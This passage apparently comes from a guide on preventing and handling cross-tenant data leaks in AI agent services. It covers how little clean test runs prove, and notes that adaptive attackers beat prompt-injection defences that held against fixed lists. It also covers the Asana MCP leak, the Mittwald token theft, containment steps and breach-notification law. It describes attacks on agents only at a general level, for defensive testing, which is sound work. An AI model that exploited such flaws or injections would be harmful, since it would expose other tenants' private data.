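The paper's headline figure, a 92% defence success rate, comes from 55 other tests that involved no prompts. In 35 of them, the researchers tried to obtain the password to a department's vector database, and succeeded twice. The other 20 tested the log entries, two of which leaked. With so few attempts, the attacker's true success rate against the passwords could be from about 2% to 19%. Neither set of tests covers tools that several tenants share, or two users within one tenant.

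An average over pairs can also hide a serious fault. With 200 shops there are 39,800 pairs, so if one shop could read all of another shop's data and no other pair leaked, the overall rate would be 0.0025%. A provider that uses this metric should report the rate for the worst pair as well.

Arceo and Narsing use the same name for a different measurement. They count a leak when a search returns at least one piece of another tenant's text, whether or not the model repeats it. The two papers' rates can't be compared, because a document can reach the context without appearing in the reply. Arceo and Narsing's measurement is closer to what the shop provider needs. Their test also included 300 permitted queries for each configuration.

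*AgentLeak* (2026) tests multi-agent systems and checks seven channels for private data, not only the final answer. It detects leaks with software that finds personal data, a model acting as a judge, and a combination of the two. Such detectors are necessary when the private data is realistic text. Markers are simpler, but a detector can also catch a paraphrase that omits the marker.

### How much a clean result proves

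The tests of credentials and filters check fixed code. If the order lookup returns the wrong shop's row even once, the provider has a bug to fix and doesn't need to calculate a failure rate. If the lookup passes, repeating the same request a thousand times adds little, except where timing matters. The provider should run these tests before every release.

Testing a model gives only an estimate of how often it fails. This matters for decisions that code can't make, such as whether to believe the story about the broken vase. Suppose the true failure rate is p and the tester runs n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

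(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, but can't rule out a rate just under that.

For the shop provider, 0.1% of 100,000 conversations is 100 failures a month. That would be the right calculation if ordinary conversations could trigger the failure. If only hostile attempts can trigger it, and the provider gets 1,000 of those a month, the bound is one failure a month. At the invented price of five cents a conversation, more certainty costs this much:

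| Clean trials | Upper bound on the rate | Failures in 1,000 hostile attempts, at most | Model usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3.3% | 33 | $4.50 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 | $15 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 | $150 |
| 36,000 | 0.008% | 0.08, or one a year | $1,800 |

The first two rows match the 90 prompt injections and 300 direct requests in Arceo and Narsing's test. The filter stopped every injection, but with only 90 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 3.3%. The filter is ordinary code, which is a better reason to trust it than the test result.

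The table's bounds hold only if the trials are independent, which they often aren't. If a tester runs 30 prompts 100 times each, and each prompt nearly always gets the same response, the 3,000 trials give little more information than 30 independent ones would, and the bound is closer to 10%.

The estimate is even less reliable against attackers who adapt, because the bound applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as the test prompts, and a real attacker looks for prompts the tester didn't think of. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat defences that had held up well against a fixed list. Testing with people, or with attack software that learns from its failures, is more informative than rerunning the old list, although the rule of three doesn't strictly apply to the results.

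The two generations of GPT models in the hotel experiment behaved differently, so a model update can make an old result irrelevant. The provider should record the model version, instructions and tool definitions with each result, and start counting from zero when any of them changes.

### Asana's 2025 leak

Asana released an MCP server on May 1, 2025, to let customers reach their Asana data from other companies' AI applications. On June 4 it found a bug that could show one organisation's data to users at another. Asana told customers that the exposure was "not a result of a hack", according to the security company UpGuard (2025). The bug exposed only the kinds of objects a user had permission to open, such as projects and tasks. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that this could have included discussions and uploaded files.

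The exact cause isn't public, and Asana's incident report gives no details of the coding error, according to Lyons, a reporter for The Register. In SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025), editor Lee Neely attributes the leak to incomplete enforcement of access control. If he is right, a test with two customer accounts would have had a good chance of catching the bug before release.

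| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1 | Asana releases the server, apparently with the bug in it |
| June 4 | Asana finds the bug, 34 days later |
| June 5 | The server goes offline |
| June 16 | Asana notifies every customer with a user on the server |
| June 17 | The server comes back |

Asana did several things well. It shut down the whole server rather than patching it while customers were connected. It also reset every connection, so each customer had to decide whether to reconnect, and it offered customers logs of their own users' activity.

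Asana's communication was weaker. Its status page called the outage "MCP Maintenance", according to the copy in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), and customers learned the real reason 12 days after the discovery. Asana then asked them to look through what they had retrieved and delete anything that belonged to someone else. That request relied on customers being honest, and a competitor may not comply. UpGuard found no indication that anybody had viewed another organisation's data.

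### Containing a leak

Suppose an alarm at the shop provider shows that a session at shop 17 received an order belonging to shop 18. Someone has to act before anyone understands the cause.

1. Stop the leak. If the fault may be in shared code, staff should turn off the order lookup at all 200 shops and leave the help articles working. If one shop is attacking others, they should suspend that shop. Both need switches that the provider has built and tried beforehand.

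2. Revoke credentials that may have leaked. David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, describes an attack on a German web host. The attacker used a flaw in its MCP server to read customers' session tokens, then compromised 56 customer projects. Fixing a flaw like this doesn't stop someone who already has the tokens. Many services accept a signed token until it expires without asking the login service again, so the provider may have to replace the signing key, which logs everyone out.

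3. Preserve the evidence. Staff should suspend the 30-day deletion of traces for the affected sessions, and copy the relevant memories and cached replies before clearing them. Restarting a server erases whatever it held in memory, so if a copy takes only a minute, it should come first.

4. Find everyone affected. The search should start from the day the fault entered the code, which may be weeks before the alarm. In Asana's case, that was apparently the day of release. For each mismatch in the audit records, staff need to identify both the shop whose data leaked and the session that received it.

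5. Remove the leaked data from where it ended up. Shop 18's order may now be in a session history at shop 17, and from there in a summary, a saved memory, a cached reply or an exported file. If it stays there, the agent can repeat it after the bug is gone. Links between each memory and its source make this much quicker.

6. Restart carefully. Engineers should first reproduce the leak in the two-shop test, then apply the fix and confirm that the test passes. They can turn the tool back on at a few shops before the rest.

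The provider can also leave the two test shops and their markers in the live system. No real session should contain those markers, so finding one there is a reliable sign of a leak, even when the audit record lists the wrong shop.

### Who has to be told, and when

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), each shop is normally the controller of its shoppers' data, because it decides why and how to use the data. The provider is a processor, which handles the data on the shop's behalf. Article 33 requires a processor to notify the controller "without undue delay" after becoming aware of a personal data breach. The controller must then notify its data protection authority, within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk to people is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell them too.

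The European Data Protection Board's guidelines treat the controller as aware of a breach once the processor has told it, so the shop's 72 hours normally start with the provider's message. The provider still has to send that message promptly, and a 12-day delay would be hard to defend if it already knew that personal data had leaked. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the 72 hours to 96 and requiring notice to the authority only for high-risk breaches, so the provider should check which rules are in force.

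The notice to the authority has to describe the breach, its likely consequences and the response, and, where possible, give the approximate numbers of people and records affected. The law allows the controller to supply this in stages, so the provider can send each affected shop a short message on the first day and the list of records from the audit log later. The message must not name other shops' customers, because that would leak their data again.

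Most US pharmacies must also follow the breach rule in HIPAA, the country's health privacy law. A company that handles patient data for a pharmacy must notify the pharmacy of a breach without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering it. The pharmacy must notify patients under the same limit, and if the breach affects 500 or more people, it must also notify the Department of Health and Human Services within that period. US states have their own breach laws, and a shop's contract may set a deadline of a day or two.

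A company with an internal agent can also have legal duties. If the agent shows payroll records to the wrong department, that may be a breach under the GDPR. But the company is usually the controller itself, and it knows how to reach everyone involved. The shop provider may have to notify 200 businesses, which then have to reach shoppers who left only an email address.
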